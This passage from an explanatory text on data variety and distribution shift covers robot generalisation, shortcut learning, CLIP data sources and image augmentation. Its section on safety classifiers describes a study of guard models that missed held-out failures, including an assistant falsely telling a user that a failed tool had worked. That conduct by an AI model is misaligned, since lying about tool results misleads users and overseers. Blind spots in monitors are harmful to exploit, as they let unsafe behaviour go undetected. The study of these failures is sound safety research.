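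### Robots in 104 homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea on longer household tasks. It describes a model made by the company Physical Intelligence to control wheeled robots with two arms. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

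Training on more locations usually means training on more data, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affected the result. Black and colleagues therefore set the length of training so that every version saw the same number of unique samples, which meant that versions trained on more homes saw less of each one. Average performance still generally improved as the number of locations grew.

They also trained a control model on data from the test homes themselves, and it did about as well as the model trained on 104 other locations. Little of the remaining error therefore seems to have come from the test homes being unfamiliar, so training on more homes might not have helped much with these tasks.

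However, both of these models had first learned from other sources, including other kinds of robots. When Black and colleagues removed that earlier training and used only the household data, performance was much worse, even for a model trained on the test homes. In the full version of π0.5, 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than wheeled robots doing household tasks.

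In further experiments, removing either the data from fixed robot arms in other homes or the data from various robots in laboratories significantly reduced performance. Removing web data did not significantly affect the household tasks, but it made the robot worse at following instructions to pick up kinds of object missing from its robot data. Covering varied places and covering varied objects seem to require partly different data sources. In the experiments with more locations, performance also improved more slowly on unfamiliar kinds of object than on new examples of familiar kinds.

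### An experiment in which more environments hardly helped

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reported a different result. The researchers used only simulated demonstrations to train a robot arm to pick up objects. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, they were surprised to find that varying the number of simulated environments had little effect on performance, either in simulation or on a real arm. In a separate test, they kept the same 5,000 environments and raised the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000, and performance improved.

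The benefit from extra demonstrations is consistent with the earlier findings. Across 5,000 environments, 10,000 demonstrations is two per environment and 50,000 is ten, both far below the 50 per environment at which Lin and colleagues stopped seeing a benefit. In their pouring task with 32 environments, going from about 4 demonstrations per environment to about 14 raised the score from 0.44 to 0.77.

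The lack of benefit from more environments is harder to explain. The Ai2 researchers suggest that picking up an object depends more on its shape and how the robot handles it than on what the room looks like. They add that a network pretrained on many images may already be robust to unfamiliar backgrounds. Each simulated environment had several rooms, and the software randomly varied the lighting, surface materials and camera positions, so even the smaller sets contained much visual variety. The researchers also say that tests with fewer environments may be needed to establish the trend.

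The test on the real arm was small, with 30 trials for each model. If a robot succeeds in 15 of 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 69%, so the test could reliably detect only a large effect. The simulated tests were bigger, but one of them overstated the benefit of variety. Raising the number of object categories from 10 to 100 improved performance in simulation, but on the real arm the benefit soon levelled off. A team that relied only on simulation would have added more categories than were useful.

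Collecting more varied data may also fail to fix some weaknesses. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot's breadth, meaning how well it copes with new environments and objects, is largely independent of the precision of its movements. A robot might recognise a charger in any kitchen and still miss the socket by a few millimetres. If most failures on the validation data are of this kind, collecting data in more kitchens is unlikely to fix them.

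### How varied data can displace a shortcut

The robot experiments measure the effect of variety but don't show how it changes what a model learns. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) worked this out mathematically for a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. A mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the prediction.

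Kawata and colleagues gave the model a copying task. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the model must predict the token that followed the first. If "cat" followed the first trigger, the answer is "cat". The general solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy whatever came next. Researchers call the part of a transformer that does this an induction head.

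The training sequences also allowed a shortcut, because the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always matched the number between the copied token and the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each gap, the first trigger is at position 4, the token to copy is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. A model can therefore learn to copy the token at position 5 whenever it reaches position 9. If the first trigger moves to position 2, the token to copy moves to position 3, but a model that learned this shortcut will still copy the one at position 5.

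Kawata and colleagues then varied the length of the gaps from one sequence to the next, but kept the two gaps within each sequence equal. The positional shortcut therefore remained perfectly accurate on the training data, unlike the background in the cows and camels example, which became a less accurate cue when zoo photographs were added.

Varying the gaps changed how strongly training reinforced the shortcut. A sequence with gaps of three strengthens the link from position 9 to position 5, and one with gaps of four strengthens the link from position 11 to position 6, so each link gets only a share of the training. But every sequence with the same trigger strengthens the same rule for finding the trigger's earlier occurrence. With enough variety in the gaps, that rule becomes stronger than any single positional link, and the model copies correctly even when the gaps are unequal.

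To measure variety, Kawata and colleagues use what they call the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gaps of length ℓ, then

R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths

The top of the fraction reflects the strongest positional link, and the bottom reflects the general rule. If every gap has length 3, R is 1. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27. They proved that the model learns the general rule when R is below a threshold and fails on some new sequences when R is too high. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, because each trigger gets a smaller share of the training as that number grows.

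The ratio also shows why a few unusual examples may have little effect. Suppose 95% of the sequences have gaps of length 3 and each length from 4 to 8 accounts for 1%. R is then about 0.97, almost as high as with no variety. In this model, new settings need a substantial share of the training data to displace the shortcut. Longer gaps also lower R, but they require longer sequences, and doubling a sequence's length roughly quadruples the computation for attention.

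The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified training, and Kawata and colleagues gave the model some of the information that a real transformer would have to learn. They also trained a more ordinary three-layer transformer and saw the same change happen, though more gradually. The result explains one way variety can help, but it doesn't supply a threshold that a robotics team could use.

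Another mathematical result describes a limit to what variety can do. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that receives several worked examples of an unknown rule and must apply the rule to a new input. Each rule multiplies the input numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. The paper proves that a simple transformer trained on several families of such rules can also handle combinations of them that were absent from training. When a rule contained something that no such combination could produce, the model made errors that depended on how far the rule was from those combinations. By analogy, data from thirty indoor warehouses may prepare a forklift system for a thirty-first, but may not prepare it for a snow-covered yard.

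Using many sources doesn't guarantee useful variety either. Xing and colleagues' robot arm failed when every task had its own viewpoint. They attribute such shortcuts to collections whose parts each contain little variety and differ sharply from one another. The forklift company should therefore film both day and night shifts in each warehouse.

### Choosing what to collect next

How much a new setting helps depends on the task, the existing data and which factor varies, so a team has to measure it. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this with robot arms in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*. They considered eight factors, including lighting, table height, camera position and the objects' starting positions. For each factor or pair of factors, they estimated how much the next batch of demonstrations would improve the robot's overall success rate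 if it varied those factors, then collected the batch with the greatest estimated gain.

They compared this with dividing the batch equally among the factors and devoting it all to the factor where the robot did worst. The figures below are average success rates over five simulated tasks.

| Extra demonstrations | Greatest estimated gain | Equal split | Worst factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54.9% | 48.1% | 50.8% |
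| 100 | 66.9% | 55.4% | 58.5% |

A low score on a factor evidently does not mean that more data on that factor will help most. On real robots, Zha and colleagues report success rates up to 26% higher than with the other methods, although they tested each model in only about 15 trials. On a simulated pick-and-place task where the factors mattered about equally, success was 62.0% when they devoted all 20 extra demonstrations to the top pair of factors and 67.5% when they spread the demonstrations in proportion to the estimated gains.

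A team can adapt the method to its own shift list as follows.

1. Choose the factors that new data could vary, such as the warehouse, the camera model and people's clothing. Keep one set of validation data that varies in all of them, and leave the final test data alone.
2. Take one factor and remove its extra data from the training set. Train a model without these data, then train others with a third, two-thirds and all of them put back. Measure every model on the same validation data.
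3. Fit a curve to the four results. Zha and colleagues use a power law and find that four points are often enough. Read off the predicted gain from the next batch and divide it by what the batch would cost.
4. Repeat this for the other factors and spend the next batch where the gain per dollar is highest, or divide it if several factors are close. Then measure again.

The last step matters because the predictions become less reliable as the budget grows, and because the best choice can change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forklift system detects 80% of people in the validation footage. The curves predict that spending $10,000 would raise this to 86% if the money went to four new warehouses, 83% if it went to a second camera model, and 81% if it went to more filming in the current warehouses. The company should pay for the warehouses first. If four more warehouses would then add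 only two points and a second camera model would still add three, the next $10,000 should go to the cameras.

Training and testing so many models can cost more than collecting the data, especially if each test needs a real robot. Zha and colleagues also built curves without robot trials, using the similarity between the model's internal representations of the training images and of images from the target environments. These curves guided collection about as well in most of their tests.

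A curve based on average accuracy will understate the benefit of more data on rare but dangerous cases. If visitors without reflective vests make up 2% of the people in the validation footage, raising their detection rate from 50% to 90% adds only 0.8 points to the average. The company would put visitors at the bottom of its spending list, even though it rated failures to detect them as very serious in its shift list. It can avoid this by drawing a separate curve for visitors, or by giving each missed visitor more weight in the score.

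## Choosing data sources for large pre-trained models

Few teams collect all their training data themselves. The forklift company would probably start from a vision network that someone else has pretrained on millions of images, then train it further on warehouse footage. It can't film more settings for the pretraining stage, but it can choose between networks pretrained on different collections. Developers who do their own pretraining can choose the collections directly. The choice matters because each source prepares a model for some shifts and not others, and adding a source can make a model worse.

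### Why CLIP was robust

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with a phrase for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a duck", and picks the closest match.

CLIP's robustness was surprising because years of research on training methods had done little to improve robustness on the same tests. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also had high effective robustness on sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions.

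OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the cause was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of images, the kinds of images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss (the training objective that rewards correct matches between pictures and texts).

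They ruled out the number of images without a new experiment, because Miller and colleagues, among others, had already found that training on less of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and ordinary labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained one model on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Because half a million captions may be too few to teach a model much about language, the researchers repeated the experiment with the text-reading half of OpenAI's model, already trained on all 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective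 robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the text from a collection that does produce robust models. The collection, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They pretrained a network on the images alone, using a method that matches altered copies of the same photograph. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

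Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred tests with different prompts, some of which surrounded the class name with random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the rise matched what mixing in random guesses would produce. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation was the kinds of images. The evidence for it is partly the elimination of other explanations and partly a direct comparison, in which models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's training data as more diverse, but their experiments don't identify which property of the images mattered. Text may help in other circumstances. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and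 colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found an advantage for models trained with text when the captions were descriptive and consistent and the model was then adapted to a new task.

A smaller collection of images might do as well as a huge one if the kinds of images matter most. Feuer and colleagues trained a standard network with ordinary labels on 2.4 million images from four sources. Its average accuracy on the shifted test sets was comparable to that of a CLIP model that used the same type of network but was trained on 400 million images. However, the task had only 100 classes, and they chose every image to show one of them, whereas OpenAI had not built CLIP's collection for any particular task. The result is encouraging for a team with one known task, but it doesn't show that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million for every purpose.

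### Mixing sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six sources of image-text pairs: Flickr, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, Wikipedia, Reddit, and two collections gathered from across the web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million examples from each.

No source was best on every test. Models trained on any of the six sources showed the same trend between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy, but Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. Wikipedia's images did not always give better results than sources with little filtering, despite Wikipedia's careful editing.

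A model trained on a mix of sources may be less robust than one trained on the best source alone. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on 7.5 million examples from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. Its effective robustness lay between that of models trained on 15 million examples from each source alone. Using all 30 million examples hardly changed this result. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level towards the other's.

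They explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Each dataset has a direction along which its two classes differ, and a classifier learns the direction of its training data. Let θ be the training direction, θ₁ the direction in ImageNet and θ₂ the direction in the shifted test set. If the two test sets are equally noisy, then

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ [cos(θ₂, θ) / cos(θ₁, θ)] × probit(ImageNet accuracy)

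where cos(θ₂, θ) is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The number of training examples doesn't appear, because it affects both accuracies in the same way and cancels.

Suppose ImageNet's direction is 0° and the direction for sketches is 60°. A source at 0° gives a slope of 0.5, and a source at 30° gives a slope of 1. If the two signals are equally strong, an equal mixture has an average direction of 15°, which gives a slope of about 0.73. A model that is 80% accurate on ImageNet would be 66% accurate on sketches if it were trained on the first source, 80% if trained on the second and 73% if trained on the mixture.

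Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mixing data sources dilutes the robustness of the best one. This is true of each shift separately, but a product usually faces several. A mixture that is fairly good on both sketches and odd viewpoints may suit a team better than a source that is excellent on one and poor on the other. Adding data can also raise accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets, which benefits users even if effective robustness stays the same. The experiments don't support leaving out a source just because it lowers the slope.

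These results do support testing each source before mixing it in. A developer can train a small model on each candidate, measure it on several kinds of shift, and give the better sources a larger share. The developer can also estimate a mixture's robustness before training on it, by averaging the outputs of models trained on the separate sources. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with two sources, the result fell on the same line as a single model trained on both, although their experiments used collections much smaller than OpenAI's.

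*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) later found similar differences for individual image features. It tested 84 CLIP models on ImageNet photographs labelled for features such as pose, background and lighting. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while models trained on OpenAI's own collection were more robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION examples all followed the same trend, so more data from the same source evidently didn't correct that source's particular weaknesses. CLIP models as a group were also less robust than other models to unusual poses and to objects only partly in view, which would concern a company trying to detect kneeling workers behind shelves.

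### Drawings in the training data

CLIP may be robust because its training data already contained images like those in the tests. Images collected from across the web include sketches, paintings and cartoons, so a test set of sketches is a new domain for a model trained on ImageNet but perhaps not for CLIP.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term domain contamination for training data that includes other images in the same style as the test images. The more familiar problem is training data that includes copies of the test images themselves. In earlier work, Mayilvahanan and other colleagues removed near-copies of test images from LAION and found that CLIP still generalised well. But removing a copy of one sketch of a duck leaves every other sketch in place, and about 11 million drawings and other renditions remained in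 the cleaned dataset.

To remove the whole domain, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (realistic fine texture), rendition (flat or simplified texture) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of each classifier's selections would be correct. From 200 million LAION images, the classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

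The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets with and without renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained images from the wrong domain.

| Training data (about 57 million images) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
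| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on drawings and paintings was less than half as high. The second row is the most informative because a random sample of LAION also differs from the natural images in other ways. For example, it contains many collages and images that are mostly text. Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

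The model trained only on natural images also matched ordinary CLIP models in effective robustness on shifts between kinds of photograph, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but lost much of that robustness on sketches and art. The loss of accuracy on renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs didn't seem likely to fix it.

Much of the apparent generalisation to new domains therefore came from training data that already covered those domains. Training on photographs did help the model somewhat with drawings, since 17.8% is far above chance in tests with so many classes. A model trained on many photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions than a model trained on few photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give the best ratio of renditions to photographs as 1:3 to 1:1 in one place and 1:1 to 3:1 in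 another, but both ranges include an equal mix.

Whether a pretrained model generalised to drawings or had seen them in training matters when the product will encounter something rare on the web. It doesn't matter to someone who only needs the product to recognise drawings. Suppose the forklift company wants to use thermal cameras at night. A pretrained network's good scores on sketches and cartoons would be weak evidence of how well it will recognise people in thermal images, because the web has many more cartoons than thermal images. The company should find out whether the training collection contains thermal images, and test the network on its own recordings either way.

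### Safety classifiers for language models

Language models present the same problem, because they learn from so much text that developers struggle to find a test that is new to them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and flag unsafe behaviour. Developers have trained existing guard models on large safety datasets, so a failure that seems new may already be in the training data.

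Like Mayilvahanan and colleagues, they controlled the training data instead of searching for an unfamiliar test. They trained guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure. These included extreme flattery, insecure computer code and lying about the results of software tools. They used another language model to check samples of the training conversations for the excluded failures. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of the samples, and most of those flags were mistakes.

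On average, a guard model caught 39% of the excluded failures when limited to few false alarms on familiar, safe conversations. One missed failure resembles the shortcuts described earlier. In the training data, whenever an assistant used a software tool, the tool worked and the conversation was labelled safe. In a test conversation, the tool failed but the assistant told the user it had worked. The guard model classified the conversation as safe, apparently because it had learned to treat any tool use as harmless.

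The pretraining data probably covered flattery and deception, and Feng and colleagues accept that the test topics were not new to the models in that sense. But the models learned what to count as unsafe from a much narrower labelled set. Broad pretraining evidently did not make up for gaps in that set, so developers need to check the coverage of both the pretraining data and the labelled data.

### When more data makes a model worse

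Missing data is one risk, but adding a source can also create a new shortcut. Compton and colleagues found this using four collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they compared a model trained on one hospital's data with a model trained on that data plus a second hospital's. They tested both models on data from both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

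Adding scans from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the 108 comparisons, and in 51% when the total number of scans was kept the same.

The likely cause is the shortcut described earlier, in which a network recognises the hospital and relies on how common the disease is there. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of scans in one hospital's collection and 1.3% in another's. Guessing by hospital would raise accuracy for sick patients at the first and healthy patients at the second, and lower it for the other two groups. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell.

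A simpler explanation for some of the harm may be that adding scans from a hospital where a disease is rare can make a model less likely to diagnose it at any hospital. Compton and colleagues saw more harm when the added hospital had fewer cases. A team can check for this by adjusting the score at which the model reports the disease.

The effect also depended on the disease. Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts, which were easier to detect, but seldom with pneumonia. When the medical signs are hard to see, identifying the hospital does more to improve a network's predictions.

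Removing scans until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but sometimes the balanced data produced a worse model than one hospital's data alone or the unbalanced combination. Before merging two sources, a team should at least compare how common each label is in them, then test the merged model on every combination of source and label.

Changing the balance of the training data can also improve a model in some conditions and harm it in others. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested large networks that predict how a physical system, such as a fluid or a wave, will develop. The training data came in three versions of equal size: one mostly of simple cases, one balanced and one mostly of complex cases. Complex cases had a more complicated starting state and changed more between frames than simple ones. The table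 gives the average prediction error relative to the size of the true values, so lower is better.

| Test conditions | Mostly simple | Balanced | Mostly complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| New combinations within the training range | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Starting states outside the range | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Speeds of change outside the range | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
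| Both outside the range | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

The balanced and complex versions had almost identical average errors here, but the complex one's error was 9.5% lower on complicated, fast-changing cases and 7.6% higher on simple, slow-changing ones. None of the three helped much with speeds of change outside the training range, where the error remained nearly twice as high as in familiar conditions.

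Pretraining on other physical systems also had mixed results. Chu and colleagues compared pretrained networks with networks of the same size trained from scratch, using five designs and eight types of physical system. The pretrained network did worse in 37.5% of the comparisons. Pretraining cut one design's error by 38% on one system but roughly tripled it on another. A team considering a pretrained model should therefore also train a version from scratch, if it has the resources, and compare the two on its own held-out domains.

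### Training proportions that differ from use

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that in many settings a model can perform better on test data if the proportions of each kind of case in its training data differ from those it will meet in use. This can happen even when the kinds of case are unrelated, so that learning about one doesn't help with another.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the forklift system does 90% of its work on the day shift and 10% on the night shift, the company can afford to label 1,000 clips, and the error rate on each shift, in percent, is 2,000 divided by the number of labeled clips from that shift.

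| Day clips | Night clips | Day errors | Night errors | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 2.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 750 | 250 | 2.7% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Matching the training clips to the proportions in use wastes effort on the day shift, which already has so many clips that adding another improves the model little. Moving 150 clips from the day shift to the night shift raises day errors by about half a point and cuts night errors by 12 points, but moving too many is no better than matching the proportions in use.

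More generally, suppose error follows the same power law for every kind of case, falling in proportion to 1/n^a with n examples of that kind. The average error is then lowest when each kind's share of the training data is proportional to p^(1/(1+a)), where p is its share in use. Here a is 1, so the shares should be proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 3 to 1. The best split will be different if one kind of case is harder to learn or has errors that no amount of data will remove. The company could estimate the curves with small training runs, as it did when deciding what to film next. It should also keep people equally common in the day and night clips, or the model could learn to use darkness as a cue for whether someone is in the lane.

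If a model does better when its training data is distributed differently from the test data, that could just mean the training method was poor. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) raises this objection to some earlier results, in which researchers had fixed the method in advance. Even so, it proves that for some tasks with yes-or-no inputs, an efficient method can learn from training data with some other distribution but not from data with the test distribution.

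The direction of the mismatch between a data source and the target data also matters. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses a form of regression, in which a model predicts a number from many input features. Some features vary so little in the target data that the model has trouble learning their effect. If another source contains more variation in those features, an example from it can be more useful than one from the target. If the source contains less variation, its examples improve the rate at which error falls only when they far outnumber those from the target.

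## Altering existing examples: data augmentation

With data augmentation, a team that has no night footage can darken its daytime footage and reuse the labels. Training software usually makes a new alteration each time it uses an image, so in a hundred passes through the data, a model trains on up to a hundred versions of each image.

Some alterations remove shortcuts from the training data. If software randomly recolours the ground in photographs of cows and camels, green ground no longer predicts the label "cow". But an alteration can also make a label wrong, and one that prepares a model for some shifts may make it worse on others.

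### When an alteration changes the label

Write t(x) for the altered version of an input x. Augmentation gives t(x) the same label as x, which assumes that

P(Y | t(x)) = P(Y | x)

Flipping or rotating an image can make its label wrong. A mirror image of a cat is still a cat, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Road signs have the same problem. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) points out that flipping or rotating images confuses left-turn signs with right-turn signs. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), adding flipped signs to the training data lowered average recognition accuracy by more than 6.5%. Part of the problem was the no-parking sign, which in much of Europe has a single diagonal bar. Flipping the sign reverses the diagonal, so a simple model trained on both versions learns something like a cross, which is the marking on the no-stopping sign. When a flipped sign has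 its own meaning, a team can keep the image and correct the label, for example by relabeling a flipped left-turn sign as a right-turn sign.

A model for many clinics has to tolerate the changes in skin-lesion colour that lamps and cameras cause. But certain colours go with particular stages and classes of melanoma, as *Leveraging Adaptive Color Augmentation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes, so recolouring a lesion too much could turn a picture of one condition into a picture of another. *Convolutional Neural Network Committees for Melanoma Classification* (2017) describes a reasonable compromise. The researchers varied colours only in the ways that colours already varied across the training images. A specialist inspected samples recoloured with increasing strength, and the researchers stopped at the point where the lesions began to look unnatural.

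Experiments with recolouring have had mixed results. In *Data Augmentation for Skin Lesion Analysis* (2018), a combination of geometric and colour changes gave the best melanoma classifier. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) reports a large improvement from a learned model of skin colour, but the model had also trained on the unlabelled test images, so the benefit at a new clinic could be smaller. *Colour augmentation for improved semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021) found that colour changes helped some training methods for outlining lesions and harmed others. The researchers suspected that hue changes were destroying a useful cue, but removing the hue changes did not help.

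An alteration can preserve the label and still teach the model something false. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a method that keeps the lesion and repaints the surrounding skin in different tones, with realistic texture, so that a model cannot rely on skin tone. When the researchers used a single flat colour instead, performance fell sharply, apparently because the model had learned to use the artificial background as a new shortcut.

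An alteration may also suit some classes and not others. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) cites experiments on ImageNet in which ordinary crops and colour changes made accuracy more uneven between classes. A tight crop of a zebra still shows stripes, while a tight crop of a bus may show only a wheel. A team should look at a sample of altered images from every class and compare each class's accuracy with and without the alteration.

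### Common alterations

The simplest image alterations imitate ordinary differences between photographs. A random crop cuts out part of an image and enlarges it, which changes the object's size and position. Changing the colour and brightness imitates different lighting and cameras. Adding noise changes each pixel by a random amount, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

A team has to choose which alterations to use, how often and how strongly, from an enormous number of combinations. AutoAugment, an early automated method, searched for a good combination, but such searches often relied on small models trained on small datasets. *RandAugment* (2019) replaced most of the search with two settings, N and M. For each image, the software picks N alterations at random from a fixed list and applies them at strength M, and the team tries a few values of N and M on the real task. This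 matched or beat the earlier automated methods on several standard datasets. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reports that larger networks and larger training sets needed stronger alterations, possibly because strong alterations to a small dataset leave too much noise and too little signal.

Two other methods combine pairs of training examples. *mixup* (2017) introduced a weighted average of two images, with the same average of their labels:

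new image = r × first image + (1 − r) × second image
new label = r × first label + (1 − r) × second label

If r is 0.7, a cat blended with a dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two images' labels by area. Both methods set the label by a rule that can give the wrong answer. A pasted rectangle may contain only sky, but the label still counts it as part of the object in the source image. Blending an empty lane with an occupied one produces an image of a faint person in the lane, which the rule labels as only partly "stop", although a forklift should stop fully.

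### AugMix

A model trained on one kind of distortion tends to memorise it and may fail on others. Stacking many random alterations adds variety but soon makes the image unrecognisable. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems by altering several copies of an image at random and then blending them with the original. The procedure for one image x is as follows.

1. Make three copies and put each through its own chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). Call the results c₁(x), c₂(x) and c₃(x).
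2. Draw three weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1, and use them to mix the copies: x_aug = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x).
3. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution and blend the mixture with the original: x_mix = m × x + (1 − m) × x_aug.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered image. Run the model on the original and both altered images, and penalise it if the three predictions differ.

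For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the three chains change it to 40, 200 and 140, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give a mixture of 8 + 100 + 42 = 150. If m is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 150 = 130. The software repeats this calculation for every pixel in the image, using the same weights.

The penalty in the last step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far several probability distributions are from their average. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the model's predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered images, and let M be their average. Then

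JS = [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3

where KL(p, M) is the sum of p(y) × ln[p(y) / M(y)] over all possible answers y. Training minimises

L(p₀, y) + λ × JS

where L is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original image and λ sets the importance of consistency. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the altered versions, with "cat" as the only alternative. The average is 0.6, the three KL terms are about 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and JS is about 0.137. It would be zero if the three predictions were the same.

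Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on ImageNet-C without the augmentation operations that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, the mean corruption error fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and the error on uncorrupted photographs fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. This was a record in 2019 for a network trained on ImageNet alone.

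They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. These error rates are for another network on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the consistency penalty | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without the penalty | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

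Random variety alone accounts for well over half of the improvement. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing was not always better.

### Gains on noise and losses on fog

An average over many corruptions can hide large losses on some of them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise and another with AutoAugment, without its brightness and contrast operations. They compared both with a network trained with only the usual flips and crops. The table gives accuracy on corrupted test images.

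| Corruption | Flips and crops only | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 types | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by six points, but accuracy fell by 18 points in fog and 25 points at low contrast. It also fell from 96% to 94% on undamaged images. A team that looked only at the average would approve the training despite these losses.

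Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail, such as fur. Models use both, and some networks exceeded 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only high-frequency detail that people could barely see. Noise is strong relative to the fine detail in a natural image, so a model trained with noise learns to ignore that detail and depend on broad patterns. Fog and low contrast mainly alter these broad patterns.

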